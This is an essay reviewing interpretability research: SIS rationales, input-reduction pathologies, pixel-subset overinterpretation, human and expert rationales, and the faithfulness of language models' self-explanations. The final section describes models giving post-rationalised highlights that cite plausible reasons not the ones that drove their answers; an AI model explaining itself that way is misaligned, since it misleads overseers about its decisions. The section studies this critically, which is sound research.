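Known features in the data aren't necessarily the features a network has learned to use. This problem also affects a DNA test in *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced SIS. The test used 422 networks, each trained to predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and compared rationales for their predictions with binding patterns that biologists had already catalogued. SIS rationales were closer to the known patterns than those of the other methods. Carter and colleagues argue that a network must reflect the biology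 to predict binding so accurately. That is an assumption, but it has some support, because SIS returned short sequences matching the known pattern for a protein they examined closely, even though the method does not favour neighbouring letters.

SIS searches for a small set of features that keeps the model's output above a threshold when average values replace the rest. It removes features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the output least, then builds the set from the last features removed. It then hides that set and repeats the search until the remaining features no longer reach the threshold. In the four-word text, where either $\{a,b\}$ or $\{c,d\}$ is sufficient, it returns both pairs. Together they are complete, because removing both leaves too little for the prediction.

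### Questions reduced to one or two words

A small sufficient set of tokens can also be nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They shortened the questions in SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and VQA (questions about a picture), and the second sentence of each pair in SNLI. The average length fell to 2.3 words on the first two tasks and 1.5 on SNLI. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", yet the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

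People did much worse with the shortened inputs. The table covers 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | People, full input | People, shortened input |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

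These results could mean that the models depend on very little of the question. The models still had the paragraph, picture or first sentence, and a paragraph about Astor's money may contain only one likely answer. In that case, the word "did" would fairly reflect how little of the question the model needs.

Or the models may respond strangely to fragments they have never seen in training. Feng and colleagues favour this explanation and connect it with neural networks' tendency to be overconfident on meaningless inputs. In one example, a paragraph mentions where the Panthers and the Broncos practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. The procedure deletes "Broncos" first. The model's answer and confidence hardly change, although the remaining words don't show which team the question is about. But this deletion alone doesn't prove that the model ignored the name. Replacing "Broncos"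 with "Panthers" would be a better test, because a model that then switched its answer must have been using the name.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than a point, while the average length of the shortened questions on SQuAD rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The average length rose only to 2.2 words on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA. The models evidently didn't need to be confident about the fragments to do the task, which favours the second explanation, at least for SQuAD. However, the extra training may also have changed how the models handle full questions, so the result doesn't show what the original models used.

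*Prompt Minimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to the prompts of large language models, where many different prompts can produce nearly the same output. It cites evidence that large numbers of blank or masked tokens lower these models' accuracy, so a mask token is not a neutral filler for them either.

### Five per cent of a photograph

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to tell real patterns from strange responses. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they kept the 5 per cent of pixels that a SIS-style search removed last, about 51 of 1,024, and replaced the rest with the average value over all images. Four people who saw only the kept pixels from 100 photographs correctly classified 19.2 per cent of the photographs, compared with 10 per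 cent expected from guessing. The table gives the accuracy of three networks.

| Network | Full photographs | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude from the retrained networks that the selected pixels contain real patterns that carry over to new photographs. They call a model's reliance on such patterns *overinterpretation*. But the search chose the pixels to support the class that a network had predicted from the whole photograph, so the pixels' positions could reveal that class, as in the one-pixel codes of L2X. A retrained network can learn from these positions as well as from the colours. Retraining succeeded even when one type of network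 had chosen the pixels and another learned from them, but the second type could learn a code in the positions just as easily.

The figures for random pixels are more reliable, because random positions carry no information about the class. A retrained network can correctly classify half of the photographs from about 51 random pixels, so pixels that look meaningless to people contain a good deal of information. The remaining 40 points or so could come from better pixels, from a code, or from both. Training a network on random subsets and testing it on the selected ones could help separate these explanations.

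Results from networks that had not been retrained on the selected pixels give more reason for doubt. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8 per cent of the subsets chosen using it, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8 per cent. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network relies on different patterns in the data. The subsets may also work because of quirks in how a particular network responds to images that are mostly blanked out. The search tests many altered images, so it has many chances to find such quirks.

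Even the position of the selected pixels can mislead a user about where a model looks. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the photographs, but Carter and colleagues traced this to how their search broke ties. A second search method found different subsets that were also sufficient.

Other findings suggest that the small sets do reflect how the networks handle whole photographs. The sets were smaller for photographs that a network misclassified than for those it got right, even though its lower confidence on the misclassified ones should have made the sets larger. On ImageNet, the selected pixels were often outside the object, for example on bamboo for a giant panda or on the sky for a traffic light. Such backgrounds could plausibly help a classifier on ordinary photographs. To confirm that, researchers would need to test the network on photographs that show pandas and bamboo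 separately.

### Human rationales as a probe

People's highlights are another independent set of tokens to compare with a model's behaviour, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, unlike a planted shortcut, they don't provide a known answer about what the model relies on. In the 2018 work on SIS, Carter and colleagues gave an LSTM only the sentences that people had marked as evidence about a beer's smell. The predicted rating hardly changed for some reviews and fell sharply for others. The SIS rationales overlapped more with the marked sentences when those sentences alone were enough for the LSTM's prediction (a correlation of 0.49), which is some evidence that SIS selects tokens the model uses.

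Kamp and colleagues tested whether the sufficiency score of a human rationale predicts how useful the rationale is for training. They fine-tuned four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on six text datasets and measured usefulness in two ways. In the first, a model learned to mark the rationale tokens. In the second, an extra loss pushed the classifier's attention towards the tokens that people had marked. If a low (good) sufficiency score indicates an informative rationale, lower scores should accompany better results on both measures.

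The score had no relation to how well models learned to mark the tokens. For the attention loss, the largest correlation across datasets was −0.49, for BERT, which could easily be due to chance with only six data points (p = 0.33). The loss had mixed effects, raising BERT's average score in six of fourteen versions of the tasks. The clearest gain was 14 per cent in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data.

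For individual texts, the relation was mostly the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues expected. On the task where the attention loss helped BERT most, BERT trained with that loss was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues infer that a high score reflects the influence of the surrounding words more than any weakness in the rationale.

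Part of this gap may come from how the score is calculated. If it uses the probability of the correct label, as in the paper's example, texts that the classifier gets wrong can't have very high scores, because that probability is already low and can't fall much further when the context is removed. Using the predicted class would remove this effect. The other results still count against treating the sufficiency score as a general measure of a rationale's quality, but none of them tests whether the score identifies the words a fixed classifier used.

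Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, a clinical study of 128,649 pathology reports. The task was to classify each report by the part of the body where the cancer began. Specialists had marked nearly 100,000 rationales, which averaged 14 words, about 4 per cent of a report. The researchers trained two classifiers on the rationales alone, on the reports without the rationales, and on the full reports, then tested each version on full reports.

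| Classifier | Trained on rationales | Trained on complements | Trained on full reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accuracy | 80.1% | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| Standard, F1 averaged over classes | 43.7 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| With phrase-level attention, accuracy | 78.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| With phrase-level attention, F1 averaged over classes | 42.6 | 57.9 | 59.7 |

Removing the passages that specialists considered decisive barely changed accuracy but lowered the averaged F1 by one to two points, which suggests that the passages matter somewhat more for rare cancers. A pathology report may name the affected organ several times, and a classifier can learn from any of these mentions.

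The test has two limits. First, the model trained on 14-word extracts was tested on reports of about 550 words, so its lower accuracy doesn't prove that the extracts lack the necessary information. Second, the models trained on complements were tested on reports that included the decisive passages. Their results show that the classifier can learn the task without the highlights, but not that it ignores them when they are present. In fact, the attention of these models overlapped with the specialists' highlights about as much as that of models trained on full reports.

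Metzner and colleagues also added the rationales to the full reports as extra training examples. Averaged F1 rose from 56.7 to 57.1 for the standard classifier and from 59.7 to 61.7 for the other. Adding the same number of new reports instead raised F1 to 61.1 and 62.5, respectively. Keeping only rationales with good sufficiency scores helped in some cases but not others.

### What the legal experts could judge

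In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, a legal expert rejected most of the rationales that mask optimisation and the ensemble extracted from ten cases. This expert saw only the extracted passages, from one of the two methods or from another expert, and judged whether they supported a violation and were enough to establish one. The other expert had marked the relevant passages in the same cases, knowing which right was at issue and that the court had found a violation. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines on twelve pilot decisions.

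This procedure measures plausibility, because neither expert saw how the classifier behaved. The second expert would have given the same verdict if the same passages had come from a different classifier. When an expert rejects a rationale, the classifier may rely on legally irrelevant text, or the method may have failed to find the text it relies on, and the verdict can't distinguish these two cases.

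The extracted fragments can still suggest what to test. The paper prints 25 that the ensemble extracted from a property dispute, *Malayevy v. Russia*. Fourteen of them contain a paragraph number, usually with the end of one paragraph and the first word or two of the next, as in "family . 12 . on 15". A lawyer has no use for these, but a classifier might respond to the number of paragraphs or to the dates that open them, if cases with violations tend to have longer factual accounts. Or the attribution methods may favour punctuation and numbers. Renumbering the paragraphs, or removing the numbers from all the cases, would show whether the classifier depends on the numbers.

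Removing the ensemble's rationales lowered F1 barely more than removing random text did, so the classification scores don't show whether the model uses the selected tokens. Most of the drop may come from the gaps left in the text rather than from the loss of these particular fragments.

The study also used three large language models from 2024 to judge the rationales in place of the second expert. The best, Llama 3.1, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) on whether rationales were sufficient. With only 30 sets of passages, the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Newer models may agree more closely with lawyers, but that agreement would still only measure plausibility.

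### Highlights that language models give for their own answers

A large language model used as a classifier can list the words that supposedly determined its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) treats such lists as one kind of self-explanation, alongside written reasoning and statements about what would have changed the answer. It warns of *post-rationalisation*, in which a model cites sources that fit what it would have written anyway. The same can happen when a model lists words. A model asked about the restaurant review would probably list "cold" and "ignored" because people usually give such reasons, even if the restaurant's name had determined its answer.

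Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Mohsen Fayyaz and others, in which attribution-based rationales were more faithful than the highlights language models gave when prompted. The attribution-based rationales also agreed better with human ones, which is surprising because fluent models might be expected to imitate human highlights well. The models tested are now at least two years old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

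More recent work has used attribution to train the explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker, treats the most influential word as the correct one-word explanation, and trains models to give explanations built from that word. The paper calls these targets "pseudo-faithful" because nobody knows the true explanation. Redacting one word at a time can also miss words that matter. In "The food was good and the service was not bad", if either "good" or "not bad" is enough for a positive prediction, redacting "good" has no effect, so the target could leave it out.

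*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) measures what influences a model's answers by altering its inputs, then trains the model to predict that influence. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between predicted and measured influence from close to zero to more than 0.66. The low starting point suggests that, without special training, these models' accounts of what affects their answers were nearly uninformative. The improvement shows that a model can learn to predict its own responses, but it might do so from general patterns about which words tend to matter, without access to how it reached a particular answer.

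Length is a problem for these tests, much as it is for the erasure scores. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) used altered inputs to test the self-explanations of 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. It found that a common correlation measure depends heavily on how wordy the explanations are. A model that highlights half the text will include more of the influential words than one that highlights three words, but it will also include many that made no difference.

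*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations at all. One reason is that asking for an explanation can change the answer. If a model classifies the restaurant review as *positive* when asked only for a label, but as *negative* when asked to highlight its reasons first, the highlights explain a different decision. Asking for the highlights only after the model has answered keeps the decision fixed, but also gives the model a known answer to justify.
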